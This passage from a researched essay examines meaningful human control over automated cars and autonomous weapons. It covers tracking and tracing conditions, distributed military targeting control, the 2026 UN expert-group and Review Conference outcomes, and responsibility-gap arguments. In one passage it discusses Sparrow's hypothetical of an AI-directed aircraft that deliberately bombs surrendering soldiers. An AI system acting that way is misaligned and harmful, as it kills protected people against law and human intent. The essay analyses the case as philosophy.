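The tracing condition has an important limit. Among all the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system, at least one must:

- **(a)** understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
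- **(b)** understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects, given their role.

Many people could fill this role. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, suggests it could be whoever certifies the system. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, ask for "at least one, ideally more" such people, and add that they need not be the people whose reasons the system tracks. For example, a car could track legislators' reasons while an engineer has the required understanding. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the account to scientific research, likewise treats it as enough that some of the many people involved meet the conditions.

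But (a) and (b) must be true of the same person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show why with the example of a weapon that nobody intends to misuse. Its programmers know its limits well, but they do not feel responsible for how the armed forces use it, because they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions properly. The commanders know that these decisions are theirs, but they have too little training or experience with the weapon and overestimate what it can do. The programmers therefore meet only (a), and the commanders only (b). Because no one meets both, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

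This can lead to harm because the programmers could warn the commanders but think it isn't their job, and the commanders, who would act on a warning, don't know that they need one.

However, the verdict is stricter than the definition. The definition only requires a person to be *in a position* to understand their responsibility, and the programmers surely are, since they could work out that people will blame them if the weapon kills civilians. The case counts as a failure only if (b) requires them to be actually aware of this. That stricter reading fits the purpose of tracing better, because people who could have felt responsible but didn't are unlikely to prevent harm.

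A later attempt to measure tracing shows how easily the same-person requirement can get lost. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a table for automated cars that rates everyone involved on a six-point scale, with 5 as the top score. It covers four aspects: operational control, human involvement, ability to understand and use the system, and understanding of one's own moral responsibility. The score for each aspect is the highest that anyone achieves, and the final score is the lowest of these four. If *x* is a person's score on an aspect, then:

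final score = min over aspects (max over people *x*)

In a trial of the method, a car that could drive itself or be driven by hand scored 5 and 4 on the first two aspects but only 2 on each of the last two, so its final score was 2 out of 5.

The method works well when everyone's understanding is poor, as in this trial. But suppose the programmers in the weapon case score 5 for understanding the system and 1 for understanding their responsibility, the commanders score 1 and 5, and the first two aspects both score 5. The highest score on every aspect is 5, so the weapon gets full marks even though this case is a failure under the 2018 account. To match the definition, the table would have to use the lower of each person's two understanding scores and then take the highest of those, which would give the weapon a score of 1. The original scoring would make sense if different people's understanding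 could be combined, but whether it can is a separate dispute.

### Three versions of the low-sun car

The low-sun car fails the tracking condition because it doesn't brake for a trailer that everyone would want it to brake for. Whether it also fails the tracing condition depends on whether the designer who knows about the camera feels responsible for what happens on the road. Three variants of this case separate the two conditions.

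In the first case, the chief designer knows that the camera can miss a trailer in low sun and accepts that people would rightly blame the designer for a crash. The car therefore calculates the angle of the sun and, when the sun is low, gives the driver plenty of time to take over and stops safely if nobody does. Whenever the car still drives itself, it would brake if a trailer crossed the road. It tracks the facts and the reasons of designers and legislators who don't want it to drive when it can't see. The chief designer satisfies the tracing condition. The car passes even if the driver has never heard of the camera's weakness and finds the handover annoying. Someone who thinks the user must understand the system would disagree.

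The second car hands control back to the driver between six and nine in the evening, because the sun was low at those hours during summer test drives. On a December afternoon, the sun is low at half past three, but the car doesn't hand back control and drives into a trailer. Like the wolf classifier, it relied on something, here the time of day, that usually went together with the right property. The chief designer knew that the check wouldn't work in winter, accepted responsibility for it and was working on a better one, but nobody had told the drivers. Tracing succeeds, so someone can answer for the crash, but the car wasn't under meaningful human control because it failed tracking.

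The third car measures the sun's angle correctly and behaves just like the first. But the engineers who understand the camera consider any crash the driver's problem, since the manual tells drivers to supervise the car. The drivers accept this responsibility but believe that the camera sees everything. No one both understands the camera and accepts responsibility for a crash, so the car fails tracing although it has never hit anything.

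This judgment holds even though the car has a perfect record. Suppose the company switches to a cheaper camera that also fails in fog. The engineers notice but do nothing because they don't think it's their responsibility, and the drivers have no reason to suspect a problem. In the first version, the chief designer would have changed the software or stopped the sale.

### Four properties to design for

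Tracking and tracing are too abstract for engineers to use as design requirements. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore propose four properties that a system of people and AI should have. They based the list on discussions among engineers, computer scientists, designers, philosophers and an ethnographer, not on experiments.

| Property | Demands on designers and developers | Demands on users, managers and others |
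|---|---|---|
| An explicit moral operating domain | Find out which values are at stake, state where the system can and should operate, and build in limits | Know the limits, and decide when to depart from them or not to use AI at all |
| Compatible pictures of the task and of each other | Decide what the machine must represent about people and what people need to know about the machine | Learn what the machine can and cannot do, through training and use |
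| Ability and authority that match responsibility | Give people the time, information and controls to intervene | Managers: train staff and set up proper oversight. Users: engage with the task instead of signing off |
| Explicit links between the machine's actions and human decisions | Record design choices and the moral reasons for them, and make the system's actions explainable | Anyone whose decision has moral consequences, including policymakers: be aware of their responsibility when they make it |

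The moral operating domain extends an idea from the car industry, where engineers specify the roads, weather and other conditions for which they have designed an automated car. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want engineers to specify what a system *ought* to do as well as what it *can* do. Everyone knows that a hammer is for nails, even though it can also injure someone, but the proper use of an AI system is often less obvious. Some limits are fairly easy to build in, such as a virtual fence that keeps a vehicle inside an area. Moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and they are difficult to quantify, so people have to make the final judgement about the boundaries.

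The second property is about misunderstandings between people and machines. For example, a driver may think the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control, which is dangerous.

For the third property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from research on human–machine cooperation:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they can control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. A driver may have full authority to take the wheel, but if an alarm sounds only in the last second, the driver has almost no ability to act. Making that driver fully responsible would break this rule.

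The fourth property requires people who make a morally important decision to know that they are responsible for it, even if a machine later carries it out. It also requires that the human decisions that led to any outcome be easy to find. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. They consider tracing lost if nobody can identify the decision behind an outcome, even if a responsible person exists somewhere in the company. Keeping records of these decisions is difficult when many people and interacting devices contribute.

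One of their two test cases is a hiring program that scores video interviews by analysing applicants' faces, words and voices. Its makers trained it on interviews with current employees and those employees' performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and neither side receives an explanation of the scores. The program does badly on all four properties:

- Employers may want less discrimination and applicants may want a say in how they present themselves, but nobody has written these aims into its operating domain.
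- Employer, applicant and program may all mean different things by "creativity".
- A manager who merely approves the list has the authority to hire but little ability to judge the scores.
- No one can connect a rejection to a particular human decision.

It could also fail like the wolf classifier, by tracking how much an applicant resembles current staff instead of how well they would do the job.

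According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a system that completely lacks any one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but a system that has all four may still fall short. Each property comes in degrees, and the researchers do not specify how much is enough in a given setting. Researchers have gone furthest in applying the account to cars. Calvert found no explicit framework of this kind in healthcare, where a clinician is usually clearly in charge. A well-known framework for weapons is almost entirely about the operator, although many other people influence what the weapon does.

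### Control does not make the aims good

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject Asaro's demand that a person decide on each attack shortly before it starts. But they agree with the critics that existing weapons could not track the reasoning that the laws of war require. Such weapons would therefore not be under meaningful human control if they started attacks unsupervised in an unpredictable environment. The Harpy, for instance, would react to a radar but not to the school beside it, so an informed designer at the factory would not be enough for control. The two authors' account permits more autonomy than the user-centred view only if the weapon can recognise the morally important facts, or if people use it only where those facts will not change.

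On this view, disturbing cases can also count as meaningful human control. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that both conditions are met. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad, and to the battlefield features the commander cares about. The commander also understands the weapon and is clearly culpable. The same weapon could be outside meaningful human control if a well-meaning commander used it, wrongly believing it would spare civilians.

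This is less strange if the purpose of control is to keep people responsible. The criminal commander did what they set out to do and can answer for it, whereas the well-meaning one caused something they neither intended nor understood. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the definition of tracking, which requires a system to respond to the *relevant* moral reasons. If those include the civilians' claim not to be attacked, the criminal's weapon fails at tracking too. The verdict depends on treating the deployer's reasons as the relevant ones here, although the law's reasons take priority in the case of the speeding driver.

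Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues likewise call meaningful human control necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI, because people can knowingly design and use a well-controlled system for unethical ends. Asaro's moral objection also still applies, because a weapon may kill someone whose life no human being has considered, even if it tracks every relevant fact and a conscientious engineer takes responsibility for it.

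## The view that organisations and states exercise control through procedures

Some specialists in military targeting, and many governments, think control lies in how an organisation makes decisions rather than in any single person. Staff plan an attack, lawyers check it, engineers test the weapon, and a commander approves its use within limits of time and place. On this view, armed forces already control their weapons through such procedures and could control autonomous weapons the same way.

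### An air strike through cloud

*Autonomous weapons* is a guest post on the ICRC's blog by Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, and doesn't state the ICRC's own position. It starts from a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot has to hit a military compound at night, in thick cloud and heavy rain, with bombs that steer themselves by GPS. The case illustrates normal practice and draws on research that included conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

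People other than the pilot make most of the decisions before take-off. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander vet the compound and approve it as a target. The pilot receives a package with a description of the target, its coordinates, the aim points, the recommended bombs and the weather forecast. It also contains an estimate of civilian harm, which is low if the mission follows certain precautions. The flight then goes through the six steps of an attack, from finding the target to assessing the damage.

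| Step | What the pilot does | What the pilot relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the target | The planners' coordinates |
| Fix | Usually does not confirm the target by eye | The planners' approval, the aircraft's systems and the bomb's guidance |
| Track | Keeps flying towards the release area | The compound staying where it is |
| Target | Enters the coordinates and the angle, course and speed of impact | The planners' legal checks and estimate of civilian harm |
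| Engage | Presses the release switch | A computer that suggests the best moment, then satellite signals that guide the bomb |
| Assess | Reports whatever is visible | Other people's later information about the damage |

Because the expected harm to civilians is low, the pilot may not have to ask for approval before releasing the bomb. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law. If the planners had mistaken a hospital for the compound, the pilot would probably bomb the hospital without noticing the mistake.

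It is debatable whether this pilot has meaningful control. Pressing a switch on a computer's cue is hardly an informed judgement, but the pilot does expect a particular effect on a known target. In the doctoral thesis *The Distributed Conduct of War*, Ekelhof (2019) considers this the wrong question and asks how the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions. Ekelhof's answer is *distributed control*, in which many people decide different things at different times, often before anyone has chosen a weapon. The thesis applied this idea to the debate on autonomous weapons.

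The case is good evidence against the view that today's pilots personally judge every strike. It is less effective against Roff and Moyes or Amoroso and Tamburrini, who also count the commander ordering a particular attack as a user. In this case, someone chose the specific compound to be bombed. When a weapon searches for targets after launch, planners may approve only a type of target within an area. Ekelhof shows that control need not lie with the person who presses the switch, but does not thereby show that planning is enough when the machine picks the target. That requires a further argument.

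### NATO's procedure and the point of no return

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, makes that further argument. NATO's political leaders first approve broad sets of targets. The military then works through six phases:

1. Staff turn the commander's goals into concrete tasks and effects.
2. They identify particular targets, check the intelligence and the law, and rank the targets.
3. They work out which weapons could achieve the effect without excessive harm to civilians.
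4. The commander assigns weapons and units to targets.
5. The chosen unit plans the mission in detail and carries it out.
6. Staff assess the results and adjust the goals and tasks.

A weapon that finds its own targets would be one of the options in phase 3, and staff would reject it for any job it could not do lawfully.

The whole process leads up to one decision, which Roorda places at the last moment when people can still influence the violent effects. For a sniper, this is when they pull the trigger. For a cruise missile that people can reprogram in flight, it comes some time after launch. For a machine that hunts for tanks in a given area, it comes at launch, although the machine fires later.

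Whoever takes this decision has to judge whether the expected effects will be lawful. They need to know the present situation, how the weapon will behave, what may change before it strikes, how good the intelligence is, and what the law and their orders require. A commander who isn't convinced can cancel the attack or make it easier to predict, for instance by shrinking the area, shortening the mission or choosing targets that don't resemble anything civilian nearby.

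Roorda therefore thinks that the dispute over whether robots can tell soldiers from civilians is irrelevant. The laws of war require attacks to be lawful, but they don't require the weapon itself to make the legal distinctions. Even a crude weapon may be lawful where it can hit only tanks.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that following the procedure does not ensure that commanders understand the system. A staff could complete all six phases and still be wrong about what the weapon can do. Roorda partly agrees, saying that commanders and their staff should know to a reasonable standard how a weapon would respond, and that this may be harder when it runs on millions of lines of code. Roorda also describes a paradox in which commanders may restrict a weapon more as it becomes more sophisticated, because they do not understand it well enough.

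This caution works when commanders know that they don't understand the weapon, but not when they overestimate it and see no reason to restrict it, which is the case that worries Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. NATO could require a briefing by the weapon's testers in phase 3, but the safeguard would then depend on what the testers know and how well they explain it.

### Developers, commanders and operators

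Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, which summarises three law journal articles, describes control as a series of human judgements that begins with the software. Planning a particular attack comes late in a weapon's life.

Developers choose the learning technique, collect and clean the training data, and design the operator's display. Unrepresentative data could make a weapon systematically misidentify targets, and a bad display could overload operators or push them towards one answer. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, which they can't do without examining how its developers built it.

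Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and limit where, for how long and against what types of target it is used. They also train units, oversee updates and arrange new legal reviews after major changes. They must understand the risks of the particular system, but they don't have to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of a bullet. Specialists can explain the other technical details.

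Operators guide the weapon by authorising adjustments, observe what it does, and stop an attack that is going wrong. According to Just Security, they may in some ways have the least control of anyone involved in the weapon's life cycle. The weapon may act too fast for them, or they may have to watch it for so long that their attention drifts. They may also trust it too readily, or their display may hide the weapon's uncertainty. Developers and commanders should therefore deal with as many problems as possible beforehand.

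Whether operators have the least control depends on how one measures control. A developer's choice can affect every attack the weapon makes, but the operator may be the only one who can stop a strike when a bus full of civilians drives into view.

The most useful part of the account is its requirement that states specify who exercises judgement, when and where. Without this requirement, any army could claim that its control is distributed simply because it has a planning department.

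### Limits set before launch

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can supervise or stop it after launch. In his view, control depends on whether the weapon acts as an extension of its deployer's will. Deployers must know the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, and know how to set limits that narrow the range of possible results.

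Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell tanks from cars but may confuse them with bulldozers and heavy farm machinery. Its deployers have several ways to deal with this:

- They can choose the hardware. A weapon with a range of five miles won't attack a city fifty miles away, and one with a single grenade can't bring down a large building.
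- They can restrict the mission to places without farms or building sites, or to nights when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks still are.
- They can set the conditions for an attack, such as agreement between several sensors, a minimum level of confidence or a list of markings that the weapon must not strike. On soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, they might switch off the vibration sensor.

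Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", where people define a weapon's rules, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. Wood argues that people need to be in the policy loop but not necessarily in the firing loop, since otherwise anti-tank mines and long-range artillery would also count as out of control. Wood also objects that requiring human control over every attack would rule out anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades. Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid that problem by making an exception for purely defensive systems aimed at objects.

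Wood considers the anti-tank weapon to be under control even if it destroys a bulldozer despite sensible precautions. Wood compares this with a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians may be inside. The soldier controls the grenade but not all of its effects.

Wood uses the same idea against the tracking condition. Suppose a thermostat that has learned to keep its owner comfortable cools the office because the owner is wearing a thick sweater, although a visiting colleague has an illness that makes cold dangerous. The thermostat does not respond to an important moral reason, but Wood thinks the owner still controls it and simply forgot about the colleague. Wood also says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun, though not of where the bullets land, and uses that control criminally.

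The example of the gun fired into the air goes too far. The shooter is responsible because of the decision to fire, but a person can be responsible for harm without having controlled it. The ICRC told the UN's expert group in September 2026 that the laws of war don't necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but do require people to control its effects in a specific attack. The anti-tank weapon could pass this test if the limits were tight enough, but the gun would fail. Wood makes a good case that supervision is not always necessary, provided that deployers can foresee the effects. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field and assumes that deployers act in good faith.

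Wood contrasts such weapons with systems to which people hand over their will. The main example is software that recommends targets to military staff. People tend to trust a machine's advice and look for evidence that confirms it, so they may approve its suggestions without thinking. A human then makes every final decision, yet may have less control than a commander who carefully limited an unsupervised weapon. Wood accepts that good design and training can prevent this. The argument rests on general findings about human bias, not on measurements of targeting staff.

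The warning also affects Roorda's argument, which relied on people doing the planning. In 2015, Roorda called the idea of machines taking over the entire targeting process disturbing but unrealistic. Yet human judgement could shrink without a full takeover. If the staff in phases 2 and 3 merely accept what software proposes, they could contribute much less judgement even though NATO's procedure stays the same on paper.

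### Planning and engineering together

Steven Umbrello, a philosopher of technology, combines Ekelhof's account of military planning with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of design. He regards the two accounts as describing two levels of the same system. At the operational level, an organisation chooses targets, estimates civilian harm and decides which weapon to use. At the design level, engineers build the weapon to meet the tracking and tracing conditions.

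The levels depend on each other because planners need to know what a weapon does to choose it sensibly, and engineers need to know the missions, legal rules and intentions it has to serve to design it properly. Umbrello therefore wants military planners to join the design teams instead of receiving a finished product.

If an autonomous weapon kills civilians and the deaths fall within an estimate that planners lawfully accepted, investigators can trace them to decisions made before the mission. If the weapon kills far more people than the plan allowed, investigators also have to ask whether its designers made it responsive enough to the planners' intentions. Examining only the planning or only the design could leave nobody accountable for the deaths.

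Umbrello concludes that even "full" autonomy need not be a problem, because a plan constrains the weapon much as it constrains a soldier. This is most plausible for aircraft attacking targets that people chose beforehand. Umbrello admits that ground robots would often meet changing situations that no plan covered, so more would depend on their design. The proposal addresses the complaint that a procedure can run without anyone understanding the weapon, because it brings in people who do. But the argument is conceptual, and Umbrello doesn't test whether mixed teams would give commanders a better understanding.

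### What states agreed in September 2026

States have been arguing about the same question in the UN's Group of Governmental Experts, which works by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises a November 2024 draft that included a ban on using autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". In 2025, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked whether people could exercise this control before a weapon selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

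The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) largely accepted that organisations and states can exercise control through procedures. It told states to ensure human judgement and control "across the lifecycle" and listed measures such as testing, training, a responsible chain of command and limits on time and area. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair had also replaced "user" with "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. The definition now covered weapons that act "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks". "User" could include a commander, while "operator" more naturally means the person at the controls. Under the draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator sets its target parameters. Limits of the kind Wood describes could therefore help people control an autonomous weapon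 without making it less autonomous.

At the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, states argued over whether to keep the wording "human judgement and control" or change it to "control and human judgement". An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records many of their reasons. Israel thought the old wording suggested continuous human control, and said people may also exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon. Britain argued that humans exercise only some of the controls a state needs, and that focusing on one point in the life cycle would miss others. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, because an air-defence system may have only seconds to react.

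Panama wanted to keep human control partly so that courts could determine who was responsible for a war crime. Bangladesh accepted indirect control but warned that it must not become "merely remote or procedural". It also worried that loose wording would make essential safeguards optional. Canada, by contrast, wanted states to choose the measures that suited the circumstances.

The group adopted its report on 4 September. The definition in paragraph 25, quoted by EJIL: Talk!, focuses on the operator. It covers weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In a United Nations transcript from the last day, the chair distinguished a particular formation chosen by military personnel from a class of targets within which the weapon selects a target. A weapon that selects within a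 class still counts as autonomous. Amoroso and Tamburrini make much the same distinction between the two modes of the Brimstone missile.

EJIL: Talk! points out that control through advance review can be difficult when sensors, computers and weapons are networked. The parts that find, check and attack a target may change from one occasion to the next, so states may not know beforehand which combination to review.

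The South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 compared the final report with the June 2026 draft in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (“Will AI weapons with a lower threshold for ‘human control’ become a disaster?”, 2026). It found that the final report lacked many of the June draft's safeguards, including several that were already in the December draft.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report of 4 September 2026 |
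|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Life cycle | Human judgement and control throughout | Measures to reduce risk at various stages, in the chair's summary |
| Weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | Ban on use | No such clause |
| Number of attacks a weapon may make by itself | One of the things to limit | No such limit |
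| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Reportedly no such clause |

The last entry is uncertain because some version of the clause may have survived. On the final day, Türkiye told the meeting that paragraph 36D did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised. Türkiye also put on record that the text did not require constant direct human control or create new legal standards.

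The June draft had also required that states be able to predict, trace and explain what their weapons do. Russia, India and Israel said some of these terms were unclear. Italy replied that understanding how a system reaches its results helps people find bias and prevent unintended attacks. According to Hankyoreh 21, none of these terms appears in the final report.

Critics think these changes weaken human control. Supporters of the old word order, including Portugal and Pakistan, feared that "control" by itself might come to include control by machines. The loss of the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects seems more serious, because Roorda and Wood both defend control through planning by arguing that commanders can foresee what a weapon will do and limit it accordingly. The United States called the ban redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. But Israel denied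 that the law requires users to anticipate a weapon's effects before using it, and a clause that spells out what existing law requires is not redundant if states disagree about those requirements.

A week later, the chair called the report a "monumental result", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted to negotiate a treaty based on the text. Human Rights Watch likewise said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was good enough to start negotiations.

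### The Review Conference of November 2026

The next decision was up to the convention's 128 member states, which also decide by consensus. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By the middle of the November conference, it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

JURIST, a legal news service, reports that the conference ended on 21 November by giving the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The conference did not grant a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

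The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. At the September meeting, Russia had called human control important for complying with the law but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Most participating governments held that the people who wrote the existing laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria had warned in September that leaving the matter to national interpretations could undermine international law.

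Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the compromise a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots said the delay would postpone a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

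## The objection that control shared by many belongs to no one

If many people share control of a system and it causes harm, each of them may be able to say truthfully that they did their part properly and could not have prevented the result. Sceptics conclude that shared control can amount to no control. One version of the objection concerns machines whose behaviour nobody can predict, and an older version concerns large organisations, where people can lose track of who is responsible even when no machines are involved.

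### Machines that keep learning

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from ordinary devices. If someone uses a candle properly and the house burns down, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The instructions for a device, written or simply understood, tell users what it will do, and in this way the manufacturer hands control over to them. Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

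1. It is just to hold people responsible for something only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, in response to what it encounters.
3. Its manufacturer therefore cannot predict or check what it will do in a given situation, and neither can its operator.
4. So neither of them has enough control over these actions to be responsible for them.
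5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

The result is a growing class of harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn the building's traffic patterns by trial and error. One day a lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but a lift that learns this way has to make some errors, and a better programmer could not have removed them all.

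The step from 3 to 4 is the weakest. The manufacturer did not control this particular delay, but it chose to sell a lift that would sometimes cause one. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer who gives no proper warning may be responsible for selling the lift, but considers this a separate issue. Matthias also denies that statistics about how well most lifts perform can settle who is responsible for a particular error, though several critics think they can, at least in part. Premise 2 doesn't apply to systems whose developers stop the learning before release. For those, the argument has to rely on Matthias's other point, that nobody can tell what a neural network has learned just by inspecting it.

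### Who answers for a robot's war crime

The philosopher Robert Sparrow used a similar gap to argue against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), which shares its title with Article 36's later paper. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom to charge here:

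1. A war can be just only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. Even enemies deserve that much respect, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyers of the risk, and a machine that learns from experience can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged.
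3. The commander is not responsible either. Someone who fires artillery accepts that shells may land off target, but a shell does not choose its target. The more a weapon chooses for itself, the less the commander's order determines what it does.
4. The machine cannot be responsible because nobody can punish it. Punishment requires suffering that people would take seriously. A machine capable of such suffering would matter morally as much as a soldier, so there would be no moral gain in sending it to war instead of one.
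5. Since nobody is left, it is unethical to use the weapon.

Sparrow knows that armies would prefer to hold the commander responsible anyway. But this would mean punishing officers for things they could not control, so using the weapon would be unfair either to its victims or to the officer. Sparrow accepts that the weapons of 2007 were still enough like artillery that the commander could be held responsible for them. The argument applies only as weapons become more autonomous.

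A human veto would not remove the problem entirely. Sparrow describes fighter pilots whose computers turn radar data into icons marking friends and enemies. The pilot makes the final decision, but if the icon is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible for the result.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make too many of their own choices for their commanders to control them fully but understand too little to be responsible. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, think this comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, and Kony and his adult lieutenants are plainly responsible for the killings those children committed. Giving deadly tools to someone who isn't competent to use them is negligent, even if that person is nearly competent. Commanders and politicians who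 send out a nearly autonomous weapon would be responsible in the same way. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also looks for responsibility in the military chain of command.

This is a good reply when the people in charge had reason to expect unlawful killings. It is less convincing if thorough testing had given them good reason to trust the weapon, because then they were not negligent.

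### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) examined the problem of many hands in government, where many officials contribute to each policy. He prefers to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and acted willingly. He thinks two common answers distort responsibility. Blaming whoever is at the top overlooks that this person may have known nothing about the matter, and blaming the whole group ignores what each member did.

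People can offer different excuses in response to each question. Someone who tested a weapon might say that a colleague would have signed the report anyway, or that nobody had explained what the weapon was for. Thompson wants to examine when such excuses reduce a person's responsibility, and many of them probably would not.

The harder cases are those in which everyone has a good excuse. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown how a group's voting rules can produce a decision that none of its members supports. Suppose a board of three has to decide whether to release the low-sun car, and its rules are to release it if a majority is satisfied on each of three points.

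| Member | Is the camera reliable enough? | Do drivers get enough warning? | Are the limits on where it drives strict enough? | Would this member release the car? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | **The board releases it** |

All three board members think the car is not ready and vote honestly, but the board releases it. After a crash, each can say that they were against the release. Pettit takes cases like this to mean that we should hold the organisation itself responsible, since otherwise people could set up organisations to escape blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, reply that anyone who did this would be to blame for doing it. Their reply does not cover this board, whose members were not trying to escape blame.

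Their excuse is weaker if they met in one room, where any of them could have noticed that all three wanted to stop and asked for a vote on the release itself. It is much stronger if each member submitted a form without seeing the others' answers. Large projects often work more like the second case, with separate departments approving separate points.

Braham and Van Hees, in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, make the test more precise with a condition they call "avoidance potential". A person is responsible for an outcome only if others could reasonably have demanded that the person act differently. This requires that the person had an alternative with a better chance of not contributing to the outcome. If nobody involved meets the conditions for responsibility, there is a *responsibility void*. Responsibility is *fragmented* if different people are responsible for different features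 of the outcome.

These two problems are mathematically connected. In a large class of situations, a group that has no dictator can be sure of avoiding voids only if its procedure allows responsibility to be fragmented. The members of a network that shares control may therefore each have to answer for different parts of a disaster. Supporters of shared control can accept this, as long as the parts cover everything that went wrong.

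### Three small risks

Sometimes the parts do not cover everything. In another invented example, three companies supply the camera, the software and the brakes of an automated car. Each accepts a 1 percent chance that its part will develop a dangerous fault in a given car within a year, which its own standards allow. If the faults are independent, the chance that a car has at least one of them is:

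1 − 0.99³ = 0.0297, or about 3 percent

Suppose the safety limit for the whole car is 2 percent, but nobody has the job of checking it. In a fleet of 10,000 cars, about 297 will develop a dangerous fault, although the limit allows only 200.

No company has broken its own standard, and none could easily solve the problem alone. If the camera maker halved its fault rate, the total would still be about 2.5 percent. It would have to eliminate almost all its faults to bring the total just below 2 percent. If all three companies shared the reduction equally, each would need a fault rate of about 0.67 percent, but a company that knows nothing about the others has no reason to aim for that rate.

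After a crash, investigators may well find that the brakes failed. The brake company can reply that it allowed for a 1 percent fault rate and stayed within it. No single supplier is at fault for the 97 extra faulty cars, because they result from the combination.

### The person nearest the accident

In practice, people usually find someone to blame for a disaster. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisations behind it at the expense of the nearest human.

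One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open but appeared closed on the control panel, because an indicator light showed only which signal the valve had received. Much of the blame still fell on the operators who misunderstood the situation.

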